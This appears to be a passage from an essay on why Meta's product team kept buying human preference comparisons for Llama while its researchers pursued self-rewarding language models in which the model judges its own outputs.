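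In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says that models became reliable judges only with GPT-4 and its equals, and that models such as Llama 2 were not dependable enough to supervise training data. Yet the self-rewarding work used Llama 2 70B as its judge. GPT-4's success may have made the idea of using a model as a judge seem plausible, but Yuan and colleagues still had to make a weaker model work in that role, with human-ranked examples and a much better scoring prompt.

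The new techniques made the experiment possible in late 2023, but they don't explain why the researchers wanted a model to judge itself. DPO works equally well with human comparisons, and Llama 3's developers used it that way a few months later.

### Different jobs

It is also possible that nobody at Meta changed their mind, and that GenAI and the self-rewarding researchers had different aims and chose methods to suit them. This would explain why the product team kept buying human comparisons after the research appeared, while the researchers continued with self-improvement even when it didn't lead directly to a product.

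Scialom told Latent Space that after ChatGPT appeared, Meta's leaders wanted to "make a ChatGPT as soon as possible". With Llama 2, he was accountable for producing a model that could compete with GPT-3.5. Competitors no longer published the details of their methods, so he didn't know whether he needed 100,000 annotations, one million or ten million.

In those circumstances, a method that OpenAI and Anthropic had already used was a sensible choice. Scialom said on the Super Data Science Podcast that a researcher would normally want to test the effect of every decision, but that the experiments were too expensive and "you cannot spend one year to explore". The team also lacked the time to investigate a poor safety result for its 34-billion-parameter model, so it left that model out of the release. Scialom said this avoided delaying the other models by perhaps one to three weeks.

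Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary, tested the method in a single setting and left safety evaluation for future work. A research paper can leave such large questions open, but a company could hardly have released a chat model to the public on the same basis. Scialom was also wary of new research in general. In July 2024 he described how hard it was to tell which of the many promising papers would still work at a larger scale.

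Weston's interests went beyond saving on annotation. In the abstract for *Self-Improvement of LLMs*, a December 2025 talk at Columbia, Weston (2025) contrasted traditional learning algorithms, which change only a model's weights, with systems that would "self-improve across all aspects of their makeup". He included models that create their own training tasks and rewards. On this view, a fixed reward model is a limitation even if human labels are free, because it is a part of the system that can't learn. This matches the objection to frozen reward models that Yuan and colleagues made in January 2024 and later removed from their abstract.

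In the same month as the talk, Weston and Foerster argued for AI that supports human decisions instead of replacing them, so this interest was not a general preference for removing people.

The two groups' work overlapped. According to Scialom, Meta's first annotation project for RLHF was for Galactica Instruct. This was a planned successor to Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta had taken offline within days of its release in November 2022. Llama 3's developers used model graders alongside human labels, and by 2025 people from both groups were working together on J1.

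The groups' different jobs are still the best explanation for why they used different methods at the same time. Cost, close pairs and the limits of human judgment affected GenAI, the product team, at least as much as the researchers, because GenAI was buying the labels. If any of these problems had been enough to make human comparisons a bad choice, GenAI should have been the first to stop using them. Instead, it kept using them and discarded the closest pairs.
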